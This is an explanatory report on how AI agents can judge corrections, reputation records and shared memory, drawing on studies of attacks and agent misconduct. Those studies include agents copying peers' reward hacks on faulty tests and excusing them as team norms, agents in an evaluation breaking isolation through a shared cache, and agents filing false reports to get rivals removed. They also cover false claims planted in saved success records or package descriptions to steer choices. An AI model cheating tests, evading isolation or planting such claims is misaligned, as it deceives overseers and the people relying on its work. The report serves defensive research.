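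| What the receiver learns about the 300 clean acts | Acts that still count | Upper bound on the breach rate |
|---|---|---|
| All are comparable and independent | 300 | 1% |
| The owner replaced the model after act 280 | 20 | 14% |
| Only ten were as hard as the present one | 10 | 26% |
| They came from three runs of a script | 3 | 63% |
| None offered a comparable reward for cheating | 0 | None |

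(The table uses the exact formula, because 3/*n* is too high for short records.)

An operator can also choose which names to present. If each name has a 1% chance of a breach on each occasion, about 5% of names will go 300 occasions without one by luck. An operator with a hundred such names could present the five or so with clean records and retire the rest.

### When a breach starts to pay

The last row of the table describes the most serious problem, since a party that plans to cheat once will keep its rules until the reward is large enough. Kido and Ohtsubo (2026), in *Reputation and institutional certification as complementary trust mechanisms*, calculate how large that reward must be in a simple market, then compare their model with 960,029 eBay listings of Pokémon trading cards from 60,386 sellers.

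A card's value depends heavily on its condition, which a buyer can't verify from a listing. A seller can pay an outside company to inspect and grade the card, describe its condition without paying anyone, or make no claim. In the model, a good card is worth *V*, a bad one is worth nothing, and a share π of cards are good. The seller of a bad card receives π*V* by making no claim. By falsely calling it good, the seller receives *V* but loses φρ in future business, where ρ is the seller's reputation from 0 to 1 and φ sets how costly exposure is. Lying pays when

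*V* > φρ / (1 − π)

With the paper's illustrative values of φ = 0.5 and π = 0.3, a seller with a perfect reputation gains by lying about cards worth more than 0.71. For a seller with a reputation of 0.2, the threshold is only 0.14. If certification costs 0.2, an honest seller prefers to certify cards worth more than 1.00 if their reputation is perfect, or more than 0.43 if it is 0.2. For cards valued between the lying and certification thresholds, some sellers of bad cards lie and buyers partly discount what sellers say.

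The listings fit this pattern fairly well. Sellers used outside grading in 4% of listings, graded the card themselves in 33%, and made no claim in 63%. Sellers with better reputations relied more on their own grades and less on certificates, and certificates were more common for valuable cards. The card value at which certificates became more common than sellers' own grades rose with reputation, as the model predicts.

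Prices suggest that reputation and certification can substitute for each other on a single card. Among cards that sold, a one-unit rise in the study's reputation score was associated with a price, relative to the market, about 8% higher for cards that sellers graded themselves and about 7% lower for certified cards. The model predicts no effect for certified cards, so Kido and Ohtsubo suggest another explanation for the drop, which is that sellers with good reputations accept thinner margins on certified cards to sell more of them. Across the whole market, they describe the mechanisms as complements, because reputation supports cheap cards from established sellers and certification supports expensive cards from unknown ones.

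The coding agent's conformity record is a form of reputation. It covers only the corrector's past acts, whereas the grading company inspects the card itself. The record gives the corrector something to lose by cheating, at least if the corrector can't abandon its name. That may be enough for a warning that affects a small test project. But access to a live system with payment keys is probably worth more to a thief than a clean record, so there the agent needs an independent inspection of the replacement package, as the grading company provides for cards.

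Certification may also help honest newcomers. In Kido and Ohtsubo's extension of the model to repeated sales, sellers who start with little reputation and no access to certification lie so often that their reputation falls to zero. If certification is cheap enough, sellers of good cards can build a reputation instead. By analogy, an honest stranger could begin with corrections that others can inspect independently. The repeated-sales result is only a prediction, since the data don't follow sellers over time. The study also covers a single collectibles market with well-established graders, and agents don't yet have a comparable system.

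### Keeping a rule and being right

A corrector can follow its rule and still be wrong, even if it has no reason to cheat. A clean record of attaching notices to its warnings is evidence that the next warning will include one, but little evidence that the package it warns about is dead.

Some rules make false corrections rarer. In the earlier calculation, an honest corrector's objection multiplied the odds of error by 7. Suppose the corrector promises to warn only when the maintainer has announced the end of the project. If keeping that promise cuts its objections to right decisions from 10% to 2%, and it still objects to wrong decisions as often as before, the multiplier rises to 35. A receiver that is right 80% of the time would then have a 90% chance of being wrong after an objection, up from 64%. A promise to sign every message would leave the multiplier at 7, even if the corrector always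 kept it.

Hood (2026) similarly notes in *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* that a trust score that mainly reflects compliance with its issuer's policies measures whether the issuer trusts the agent, which may differ from whether the agent behaves well. More detailed logging doesn't solve the problem either because, as Wang and colleagues observe, a tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it. A complete log might show that the corrector opened the registry page before sending the warning, but the page might contain nothing about abandonment.

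A record of past corrections and their outcomes would be better evidence of accuracy than a record of rule-keeping. Each entry would list the receiver's original choice, the objection, the proposed replacement, what was later found about each, and who made that finding and when. The replacement needs to be judged separately from the objection, because an agent can correctly warn about one package and then recommend a malicious one.

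The record should also state how often the receivers were right before anyone objected, so that a new receiver can adjust for their error rate. In the earlier example, 140 of an honest corrector's 220 objections were justified, which gives odds of 1.75 to 1. The receivers' odds of error before an objection were 1 to 4. Dividing 1.75 by 0.25 gives the multiplier of 7, which a more careful receiver can apply to its own odds of error.

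Outcomes are harder to record than acts. It may take a year to learn whether a package was dead, and a receiver that ignores a warning may never find out. A record that includes only accepted corrections will probably overstate the corrector's accuracy, because receivers tend to accept the plausible ones.

Skill in one subject may not carry over to another, so Chishti and colleagues keep a separate "reputation card" for each kind of work. In their example, one agent has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate under automated tests. Another has completed only 50, at 88%, but also has 30 security audits with an 85% success rate under expert review. A single overall score would probably rank the first agent higher for a new security audit, while separate cards rank the second higher, even if the first has passed ten audits checked by automated scanners. Separate cards also mean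 fewer tasks on each card, which makes the success rates less certain. An 85% success rate over 30 audits is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about two-thirds to over 90%.

### How fully public track records can mislead

In *Track Records*, Huang simulates a community in which every outcome is public and correctly judged, and finds that the community can still fail to identify its experts.

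The agents in Huang's model try to work out how often a coin lands heads, choosing among six possible rates. Each agent tosses the coin once per round and updates its beliefs, though some agents update more accurately than others. Each then mixes in the average opinion of the agents with the best track records of predicting tosses. Agents differ in how much weight they give to others' opinions and in whether they consult only the top few or up to half of the community. They see one another's conclusions but not the tosses behind them.

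Huang compared this community with one in which agents ranked one another but formed their beliefs alone. In results averaged across 600 runs of 100 rounds each, the agents who formed their beliefs alone soon ranked the most accurate among them highly. When agents also learned from the top-ranked ones, the link between ranking and accuracy became much weaker, and average accuracy fell.

This happens partly because some agents lead the ranking by chance after a few tosses, and everyone who consults the top-ranked agents moves towards their opinions. Later tosses don't easily correct the ranking, because the agents now make nearly the same predictions. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, an agent that predicts 70% needs about 5,700 tosses to have a 95% chance of being ahead of one that predicts 72%.

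Huang tested this explanation by removing each cause in turn. When agents waited until the 51st toss before consulting anyone, accuracy improved greatly. The link between recognition and accuracy became as strong as in the community that worked alone, then weakened as opinions converged. When half of the agents chose whom to consult at random, accuracy improved less, because some of them consulted poor predictors.

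The result depends on these assumptions. Huang contrasts it with a 2022 model by Bruner and Holman in which reliable agents come to inform unreliable ones. Agents in that model learn slowly whom to consult, see only the results of those they consulted, and can change how many they consult. Because they choose almost at random for a long time, they are less likely to all settle on a few agents who were merely lucky.

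Correctors risk converging when they adjust their own views to match those of the correctors with the best records. A single receiver that only reads the records doesn't cause this convergence, but it can still follow a corrector whose early success was luck, so it would do well to disregard short records, even perfect ones. Huang's agents are all honest, so the failure can occur without anyone manipulating the records.

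### Designs and their status

Three current designs would supply parts of a usable record, but none is ready for the coding agent to rely on.

| Design | Status | What it would provide | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilization Framework (Liu) | Preprint, September 2026, with a partial working system | Countersigned histories tied to a person | Proof that a history is complete |
| AgentReputation (Chishti and colleagues) | Conceptual preprint, 2026 | Separate histories for each kind of work, weighted by the strength of the checks | How to measure the strength of a check |
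| AGTP-TRUST (Hood) | Individual Internet-Draft, version 03, October 2026 | Signed scores with a time of calculation | How to calculate behaviour and compliance scores |

Liu uses "civilization" to mean one person, that person's permanent ledger, and the interchangeable agents that work from it. Reputation attaches to the whole unit, so the human owner bears the loss when an agent breaks a commitment. Liu has run such a system since March 2026, and by July it had handled 1,048 tasks. But it covers only agents working for Liu, so it doesn't test the exchange of signatures between different people's agents. Liu concedes that nothing stops one person from running several civilizations under different pseudonyms.

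AGTP-TRUST is part of a proposed protocol for communication between agents. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. Submission alone gives a draft no official standing. AGTP-TRUST is listed as an individual submission with no publication stream, so it is not an adopted standard or a working group's draft. It expires on 3 May 2027, and Hood describes it as an early draft with placeholders.

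Under the draft, an issuer gives each agent a score from 0 to 1, with new agents starting between 0.4 and 0.6. The issuer can also publish separate scores for the agent's behaviour, such as how often it exceeded its permissions, and for compliance, such as cooperation with audits. A receiver has to check the signature, recognise the issuer and reject scores that are too old. The draft recommends a maximum age of 24 hours for reading information, five minutes for actions with outside effects, and 30 seconds for purchases.

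These limits apply to when the score was calculated, not to when the acts behind it occurred. An issuer could have calculated a score a minute ago from the conduct of a model the owner replaced last month. The draft also doesn't require the issuer to state how many acts a score is based on. A compliance score of 0.85 might reflect twenty acts or twenty thousand, so the receiver can't calculate a bound on the breach rate.

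ERC-8004, which is already deployed, specifies registries for identity and feedback, and a third through which agents can request independent verification of their work, according to Zhang and colleagues' AgentValve paper. Xiong and colleagues recommend that the next revision tie feedback to a verifiable interaction. That would show that the reviewer had dealt with the agent, but the feedback would still be an opinion unless it also named a rule and included enough detail about the act for others to check whether the agent had followed it.

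## When repetition or a shared record makes a wrong correction look sound

A receiver that counts endorsements, ratings or log entries treats each one as independent evidence, but they often aren't independent. When five strangers tell the coding agent that its package is abandoned, the agent has much better grounds for believing them if each found out independently than if four of them repeated the first.

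### Five objections, or one objection five times

Suppose the coding agent chooses the right package 80% of the time, and a stranger is three times as likely to object when the choice is wrong as when it is right. The odds of error start at 1 to 4, and each independent objection triples them. After five independent objections, the odds are 243 to 4, so the choice is about 98% likely to be wrong. If four of the five strangers copied the first, their messages add no evidence. The odds are then 3 to 4, and the choice is only about 43% likely to be wrong.

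This calculation requires objections to be independent, meaning that once we know whether the choice was right, learning of some objections doesn't change the probability of any other. Five messages can contain anywhere from one to five independent objections.

| Independent objections among the five | Chance the choice is wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 43% |
| 2 | 69% |
| 3 | 87% |
| 4 | 95% |
| 5 | 98% |

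The agent usually can't tell which row applies, and even a small chance that the strangers share a source makes their agreement much weaker evidence. Suppose each stranger objects to 60% of wrong choices and 20% of right ones. Five independent strangers would all object to a right choice about three times in 10,000, but five strangers repeating one source would do so one time in five. A 1% chance that all five share a source lowers the probability that the choice was wrong, given five objections, from 98% to 90%, and a 10% chance lowers it to 62%.

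Strangers can make the same mistake without copying each other, for example because they read the same outdated web page or run on the same model. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, cite a paper by Guneet Kohli on panels of language models that judge other models' work, whose title describes the problem as "Nine judges, two effective votes". If five strangers also amounted to two votes, the choice would be 69% likely to be wrong. If one operator runs all five names in a Sybil attack, even 43% is too high, because the one source is hostile.

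A repeated warning can still add evidence if its sender checked the claim itself before passing it on. For example, if the second stranger opened the maintainers' page first, its message is evidence that the page supports the warning.

### A belief that came from one document

Agreement can grow while the evidence stays the same, as an incident in 2026 showed. During a test of hacking ability, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated found one another through a shared package cache and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) examines the episode using research on how people communicate in disasters.

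The agents came to believe that a scorer would read their transcripts to confirm that they had solved the task legitimately. A scorer existed, but it did not do this. According to Simon, the belief came from the evaluation's documentation. One agent asserted it, another agreed, and agents then planned around it.

The agents learned some true things about the scorer by setting traps that it triggered and recovering part of the command that ran it, but none of this showed whether it inspected transcripts. In the episodes on record, the agents that confirmed that it did were repeating the same belief and hadn't observed any inspection. By the calculation above, hundreds of such confirmations are no stronger evidence than the document alone.

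Some agents noticed that anyone could post under any name, so about nineteen of them published cryptographic keys, and agents sent several hundred signed messages. But a sender could still sign a claim it had only repeated, not observed. Simon suggests that better authentication might even help false beliefs spread, since readers may trust a claim more when its author is verified.

Simon worked from published investigations because OpenAI has not released the full transcripts. The public record doesn't show how often an agent challenged a false claim instead of adopting it, so this case illustrates the problem, but we can't use it to estimate how common the problem is.

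### Ways to detect a copy

The simplest way to detect copying is to compare wording and merge messages that are nearly identical. This catches agents that paste a warning unchanged, but a language model can reword the warning in seconds so that it no longer matches.

Another method compares sources' answers across many claims. DEPEN, a 2009 algorithm that Li and colleagues tested, estimates each source's accuracy, infers which sources copy others, and gives the copiers' votes less weight. Shared mistakes are stronger evidence of copying than shared correct answers, because two accurate agents will often agree anyway. If two independent agents are each wrong 20% of the time and pick their wrong answers at random from the same ten, they will make the same mistake on only 0.4% of questions. A much higher rate suggests copying, though two agents running the same model might make the same mistakes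 without any contact. The method also needs many claims from each source, and an unfamiliar agent may have made only one.

Software can also compare meaning and group two messages as copies if each implies the other. This catches most paraphrases, but it could also merge the reports of two witnesses who separately saw the same thing and described it in equivalent terms.

The most direct method is to record where each claim came from when an agent writes it, but this depends on agents reporting their sources. Li and colleagues told agents to declare any shared belief that a claim relied on. Agents running Qwen3.5-9B declared none for the 78 claims they made in the main scenarios, and most of the false claims from agents running Llama-3.1-8B restated something without citing it.

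### What different admission policies let through

Li and colleagues tested how well several policies keep false claims out of a memory that agents share. In each run, a team of six agents worked for six rounds on fictional material. Each agent received its own sources and could read the shared memory. When an agent proposed a claim, the policy could admit it, ask for more evidence, keep it private, or abstain. The whole team could read admitted claims from the next round. At the end, another agent answered a question using only the shared memory.

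The researchers ran 100 scenarios with each of four models: Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Claude Opus 5. Because they wrote the scenarios, they knew which claims were true and which sources copied others. The policies saw neither. The main policies were:

- Share all admits every claim.
- Majority vote is closer to a check for contradiction. It admits a claim if at least one cited source supports it and nothing in view contradicts it.
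- Model as judge shows the claim and its evidence to the same model that runs the agents and asks for a decision.
- The independent-source vote merges sources with nearly identical wording and requires at least two separate sources.
- The source-type rule admits a claim if a recent source marked as authoritative, such as an official register, supports it and nothing contradicts it.

The table gives the range of results across the four models. The last column covers only scenarios that contained a true answer.

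| Policy | False claims admitted | True claims admitted | Final answer false | Final answer true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share all | 100% | 100% | 32–47% | 65–77% |
| Majority vote | 11–100% | 10–96% | 34–45% | 62–77% |
| Model as judge | 32–100% | 32–100% | 19–45% | 40–78% |
| Independent-source vote | 12–31% | 5–13% | 11–18% | 17% |
| Source-type rule | 12–16% | 13–48% | 6–9% | 58–65% |

Admitting fewer false claims doesn't necessarily protect later readers, because one admitted copy of a false claim is enough to mislead all of them. With Llama, majority vote rejected 89% of false claims, mostly because they had no citations. The final answer was still false in 45% of scenarios, compared with 47% when the team shared everything.

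The judges differed mostly in how many claims they approved. Qwen approved all of them, while Claude Opus 5 approved 47% of the false claims and 44% of the true ones, so it was more cautious but hardly better at telling them apart.

The independent-source vote admitted a larger share of false claims than of true ones with every model, partly because of the mix of scenarios. The vote admitted nothing in the 60 main scenarios, where it never found two separate sources for a claim. All its false admissions came from 20 scenarios in which a false claim appeared beside a reworded copy of itself, and only ten scenarios paired a true claim with an independent source.

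A further comparison is more informative because it keeps the form of the second source the same and varies whether the claim is true. Each figure is the share of scenarios in which the policy admitted the claim.

| Policy | Exact copy: false / true | Reworded copy: false / true | Independent source: false / true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 90% / 90% | 90% / 95% | 95% / 97% |
| Model as judge | 55% / 50% | 57% / 55% | 80% / 93% |
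| Independent-source vote | 0% / 0% | 72% / 100% | 90% / 100% |
| Source-type rule | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 95% / 100% |
| Comparing meaning | 0% / 0% | 10% / 15% | 95% / 95% |
| Known copying | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 95% / 90% |

The samples are small, with ten scenarios per model in each cell and only two models in some cells, but the independent-source vote has a clear weakness. It refused every exact copy, yet rewording reduced the similarity enough for the copy to count as a second source. DEPEN made the same decisions as this vote with the three open models, probably because both compared wording in the same way in this test.

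The last row shows how the vote would perform with perfect knowledge of which sources were copies, which no real policy would have. It rejected every copy but still admitted 95% of false claims that had independent support, because two sources can be wrong independently. It also rejected true claims whose only further support was a copy, which could be a serious mistake for the coding agent. If the maintainers announce the end of a project and forty agents repeat the announcement, a rule that requires two independent sources would block the warning, even though the maintainers' announcement is sufficient evidence.

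The source-type rule did best overall, but it depends on someone assigning the types correctly, and a hostile stranger would have every reason to make its page look official. When Li and colleagues labelled the reworded copy of a false claim as a register document, the final answer was false in 70% of cases, compared with none when they labelled it as a web page.

Two published tools did little to keep out false claims. Mem0, a memory system, merges duplicate entries. With Llama, it merged 86% of admitted claims into existing entries, but most of those merges combined false claims with false beliefs already in memory. A-MemGuard checks whether a new claim is consistent with its cited sources and nearby memories. With Claude Opus 5, it kept about half of all claims private but rejected no false ones, because each false claim cited a source that supported it.

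When the shared memory contained one false belief and no true one, the final answer repeated the false belief in 98% of 553 cases, since the answering agent had no other source. When the memory also contained a true belief, only 15% of 160 answers gave the false value alone, and another 29% gave both. The coding agent can usually check a registry, so it need not rely on the shared memory alone. None of the policies could withdraw a claim after admitting it, and none of the 1,695 false beliefs they admitted was corrected.

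Li and colleagues also let the agents write to the shared memory but not read it. Claude agents then made 2.2 claims per scenario instead of 8.3, but the number of false claims entering the memory fell only from 28 to 27. So most of these agents' claims depended on reading the memory. The extra claims made existing beliefs look better supported but added few new falsehoods. No one has tested whether that extra agreement would fool a policy that counts supporters.

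### False corrections inside records of success

A false claim can also gain credibility from being saved alongside correct work. Some multi-agent systems save records of successful tasks and show them to agents that face similar ones. In *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface*, Ahn and Chang (2026) studied what happens when a malicious team member adds a false correction, aimed at a later question, to a task that the team otherwise gets right. Because the team's answer is correct, the system saves the whole record, including the false correction.

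Three agents running gpt-5.4-nano debated multiple-choice questions, and the majority answer became the team's answer. The researchers compared two ways of delivering the same false correction. Either the malicious agent stated it during the debate, or it was in a saved record that the system might retrieve. The table gives the share of questions on which the team switched from the right answer to the wrong one the attacker had chosen.

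| Question set | Stated directly | In a saved record, attacker absent | In a saved record, attacker present |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (reasoning) | 3.6% | 22.9% | 32.5% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 18.1% | 60.2% | 79.5% |
| MedMCQA (medicine) | 11.9% | 49.3% | 79.1% |

In one medical example, the team had to decide which drug was unsuitable for a patient with heart disease. When the attacker made the false claim directly, another agent refuted it from its own knowledge and the team answered correctly. But an agent followed the same claim when it came from a saved record, although it acknowledged the evidence for the right answer.

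Ahn and Chang measured this more closely with Gemma4-31B, whose answer probabilities they could access. Agents that had read the saved record gave the attacker's answer an average probability of 61% before any debate. Agents that heard the claim only from the attacker gave that answer an average probability of 3% by the second round.

A successful outcome shows only that the team's final answer was right, not that every statement made along the way was. In these cases, the false statement played no part in the success. Similarly, a verified result at the end of an entry in a conformity record supports only the parts of the entry that someone checked.

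The researchers tested two defences. One was G-Memory, an existing system that organises past tasks and retrieves fewer of them. The other was an auditing agent that read the records afterwards and flagged suspicious behaviour. The table shows how often the attack succeeded with the attacker present.

| Question set | No defence | G-Memory | Auditing | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 32.5% | 22.2% | 15.7% | 7.4% |
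| TruthfulQA | 79.5% | 34.2% | 45.8% | 17.7% |
| MedMCQA | 79.1% | 39.5% | 67.2% | 27.6% |

G-Memory helped largely because it retrieved the false record only about half the time. With G-Memory, a saved record alone was less effective than a direct claim on TruthfulQA (13.9% against 25.3%), so a record isn't always more influential. The auditing figures are probably optimistic, because an attack counted as stopped if the auditor flagged any of the tasks involved. The auditor never intervened, so this assumes that somebody would have acted on the flag in time. Auditing worked best on reasoning questions, where a reader can spot a false step by redoing the work, and worst on medical ones.

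The attacker also had the unusual advantage of knowing in advance which question it wanted the team to get wrong, though an attacker who wants coding agents to drop a particular package also knows its target. The study covers only quizzes with small teams, and each condition ran once.

Removing false statements would not solve the whole problem. *MemForm* (Pan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) found that genuine records of successful tasks could still lead agents to bad decisions, depending on which records the system kept and the order in which it combined them.

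### What "accepted" and "rejected" change

Many shared records label each entry with a verdict. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested how such labels affect the spread of cheating, in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents weren't sent corrections, but when an agent's honest code keeps failing and the record shows a teammate's code passing, the record works much like a correction that includes replacement code.

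Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed that test. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code and failing, or by reporting the faulty test, or it could cheat by making the test pass. Most experiments used the model gpt-5.6-luna.

Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams with a shared record of past submissions, 94% of agents that saw an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In a later experiment, the first accepted cheat accounted for most of the increase, raising gpt-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86%. Three accepted cheats raised it to 94%.

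Rejecting a cheat reduced later cheating but didn't stop it. In one experiment, 96% of agents copied a cheat labelled "accepted". Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater lowered this to 68%. In another, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents (34%) that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. That was well below 96%, but rejecting nearly every cheat didn't undo the effect of showing the code.

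Vaid suggests that agents may treat an accepted label as permission, and they often cited the label in their written reasoning. Vaid's second explanation is that the record supplies a method. Every honest solution failed, so a teammate's cheat was the only code in view that passed, whatever its label. Both probably contribute. Telling gpt-4.1 that the test was faulty cut its copying from 86% to 44%, whereas telling it that the record merely described what teammates had done cut copying only to 80%.

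The coding agent could meet the same problem in a shared build log. Suppose the log shows that another agent replaced connreef with poolwarden and that the project passed its tests. The "passed" label shows that the project still runs, but not that connreef was dead or that poolwarden is safe. Vaid recommends that a system withhold an "accepted" label until the work also passes hidden tests, and suggests that researchers test whether deleting rejected work from the record stops the spread.

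An honest warning helped most when it came early. Vaid posted a chat message that named the faulty test and the rule. After the warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, and 82% did when the record already showed the cheat as accepted. In another test, without labels, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, compared with 12 after one warning and two after a second. The warning's placement may matter too, since an honest agent's note that it had given up on the task had almost no effect when it appeared above the agent's code in an accepted record.

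Cheating also spread without any accepted labels. Vaid planted a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings, the share stayed at 12%. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. But on a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

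The result also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues found Claude Opus 4.7 much more likely than GPT-5.5 to copy teammates' cheats, so the ranking of models may change with the setting. Honest success was impossible in all of these tasks, which makes cheating more appealing than it would be in ordinary work.

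### One peer's excuse becomes a team norm

Agents can learn from peers a reason for breaking a rule as well as a method. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) gave 1,260 agents similar coding tasks with one faulty test. Each of the 420 teams had three agents running the same model and a fourth, scripted teammate. The researchers randomly assigned this teammate to announce that it had cheated and that everyone did so with such tests, to announce that it had left the test failing and explain why, or to stay silent.

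With a silent peer, 62.9% of agents cheated. The figure was 66.2% with a cheating peer and 55.7% with an honest one. These averages hide large differences between the seven models:

| Model | Silent peer | Honest peer | Cheating peer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78% | 45% | 98% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 78% | 73% | 90% |
| Kimi K3 | 83% | 73% | 77% |
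| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Only DeepSeek's behavior shifted strongly in both directions. GPT-5.6 Sol never read the peer's message. In 86% of cases, its first test run already passed the faulty test, so it had cheated before the peer wrote anything. Timing may therefore explain part of the difference between models. Agents also read in their instructions that they had already failed three times, which probably helps explain why, unlike Vaid's lone agents, so many cheated without encouragement.

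The excuse that cheating was normal practice spread more clearly than the cheating itself. Among agents that cheated, 13.7% gave this excuse after the cheating peer's message, compared with 3.4% when the peer was silent. For DeepSeek, the figures were 35.6% and 2.1%. Human and model coders agreed only moderately on what counted as this excuse, so the exact rates are uncertain, but a separate human coder found the same difference.

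Agents seldom repeated the peer's wording. One Kimi agent wrote of "the team norm", and a DeepSeek agent told its user that it had followed "the team's established practice", which was a single message from one scripted teammate. Other agents rarely challenged the message in the chat. Of 420 agents, 332 read it, but agents posted anything in only nine of 140 teams, and just two agents urged the peer to tell its user. The Claude models usually reported the cheating to their own users, in about 87 to 97% of their final reports, but those reports did not appear in the chat, where a teammate would have seen the excuse and, in most teams, no objection to it.

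## Rules for deciding whether to admit and act on a correction

In the experiments on cheating, agents rarely objected to a teammate's excuse. A platform could encourage objections by letting agents report one another and punishing rule-breakers. But this would also give agents a reason to report competitors that have done nothing wrong.

### Reports as weapons

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, ran three simulations in which agents received written rules, such as a ban on deceptive product claims, and could report others for breaking them. In one, marketing agents wrote social media posts and competed for votes from simulated users. In another, pairs of chatbots answered the same request and simulated users picked the better answer. In the third, fishing agents shared a lake whose stock could collapse. Under the simplest mechanism, any report removed the reported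 agent, which then earned nothing for the rest of the 15 rounds.

Half of the agents were bad actors. Some ran on a model the researchers had fine-tuned on bad advice and insecure code, with no training on reporting or competition. Others had instructions to win at all costs, and in two versions the instructions also hinted at or ordered abuse of the reporting system.

The fine-tuned agents filed many false reports in the marketing and chatbot simulations, and the platform removed good agents there nearly as fast as bad ones. In the fishing simulation, the same agents' reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt's explanation is that overfishing hurts everyone who uses the lake, so even a selfish agent gains by reporting the real culprits. Agents instructed to win aggressively filed false reports even in the fishing simulation, which got most agents removed within three rounds.

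The researchers then compared five ways of handling reports in twelve settings, which combined the three simulations with four kinds of bad actor. A score of 1 means a mechanism did no better than removing agents at random, and higher scores are better.

| Mechanism | What happens after a report | Worst score | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | The platform removes the target | 0.74 | 3.14 |
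| Checked | A small model checks the report, and the platform removes the target if the report holds up | 0.92 | 5.07 |
| Backfire | As in Checked, but the platform removes the reporter if the report fails | 0.72 | 6.83 |
| RepVote | Reports count according to the reporter's past accuracy, and a check follows once they carry enough weight | 1.25 | 7.65 |
| EscRepVote | As in RepVote, but each further false report costs the reporter more | 1.77 | 4.47 |

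Backfire worked very well against agents instructed to abuse the system. But honest agents sometimes file mistaken reports, and the checking model makes mistakes, so Backfire also removed honest agents, and in one setting it did worse than chance.

EscRepVote never removes an agent for a false report. It lowers the weight of that agent's later reports, using the formula

reputation = (2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + 3*f*(*f* + 1)/2)

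where *v* is the number of reports that passed the check and *f* the number that failed. A new agent starts at 2/3, which is just enough for its report to trigger a check. One false report lowers this to 1/3, and a second lowers it to 1/6. To get back to 2/3, the agent needs six confirmed reports after one false report and eighteen after two. An agent that files 100 reports can therefore include at most five false ones without falling below 2/3 at the end. Under RepVote, it could include 33.

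EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings. Ye and Steinhardt report that their best mechanism removed half as many good agents as the naive one while catching the same share of bad ones. They did not test reporters that coordinate to get around the formula. A false report that the checking model accepts raises the reporter's reputation. The simulations did not let new agents join, so an agent with a ruined reputation could not return under a new name with a score of 2/3.

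The coding agent could keep a similar tally for everyone who sends it corrections, with each false correction lowering the tally more than a true one raises it. The tally would help from a sender's second message onwards. A stranger's first message would always have enough weight to trigger a check, so the agent would also need to limit how many checks it runs for new names.

### Who may make the claim

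Ye and Steinhardt suggest that future mechanisms could treat a report against a direct rival differently from other reports. Louck and colleagues apply a similar rule to factual claims, called standing, which lets a publisher describe its own package but not declare a rival's package abandoned.

The check depends on who is speaking, which party the claim is about, and what kind of claim it is. It admits a claim if the speaker is talking about itself, or if the platform has authorised the speaker to make that kind of claim. The registry already records who published each description. A language model reads the description to identify what it claims and about whom, and the rest is a lookup. When a sentence fails the check, the software deletes it and the agent chooses again.

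Louck and colleagues tried the attack on thirteen further models. It succeeded in 426 of 840 decisions (50.7%), with rates from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 87.5% for Mistral Nemo. When the researchers deleted the false sentence, 44 of those 426 attacks (10.3%) still succeeded. Some of these successes were unrelated to the sentence. Models still chose the attacker's package in 28 cases when the entire description was deleted, and one model often misread which release date was later. After adjusting for this, the researchers put the share that survived because of the remaining text at about 7%. They had predicted that attacks would survive the deletion on at most one model, but some survived on seven.

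The attack still succeeded in all 72 cases when the researchers tried a gentler approach, leaving the false sentence in place but presenting each description as a quotation from its publisher. Adding a warning that nobody had verified claims about other packages reduced the number of successful attacks to 51. Labelling the false sentence itself as text that must not determine the choice reduced it to three. In the remaining cases, the model mistook the label for an official warning about the honest package.

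The check rarely interferes with honest publishers. It flagged 6 of 645 real pairs of packages or products. One of those pairs included a package that describes itself as a faster replacement for the other, which is the kind of claim the rule covers. In a matched comparison, checking first and deleting only the flagged sentences stopped 130 of 131 attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and changed none of 348 honest choices.

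Two published attacks get past it. In ToolHijacker, the attacker optimises the description of its own tool, which it has standing to describe. In the Criteria Attack, the planted text gives a rule for choosing, such as "prefer packages with built-in metrics", and contains no claim about any rival.

True warnings are harder to handle, because a volunteer who finds a security hole in someone else's package has no more standing than a dishonest competitor. Louck and colleagues call this the most important risk in deployment and give three answers. The software deletes only the offending sentence, the rule doesn't affect anyone who has standing, and a platform can authorise recognised security teams to issue warnings about other people's packages. They add that without this authorisation, a platform will suppress legitimate warnings.

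Authorising security teams is the strongest of these answers. Deleting only a single sentence doesn't help much when that sentence is the warning. None of the answers helps an unknown agent that noticed a dead package while doing other work, because no platform will have authorised it.

The receiver could instead investigate such a claim without counting it as evidence. The warning about connreef would become the question "Is connreef still maintained?", which the agent can answer from other sources. The labelling results suggest that the agent making the choice shouldn't see the original sentence, because models are swayed by it even when they know who wrote it. Separate software could extract the question and pass on only that. Louck and colleagues did not test this variant, and the receiver would have to run a check for each warning it pursued.

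### Changing an answer only on validated evidence

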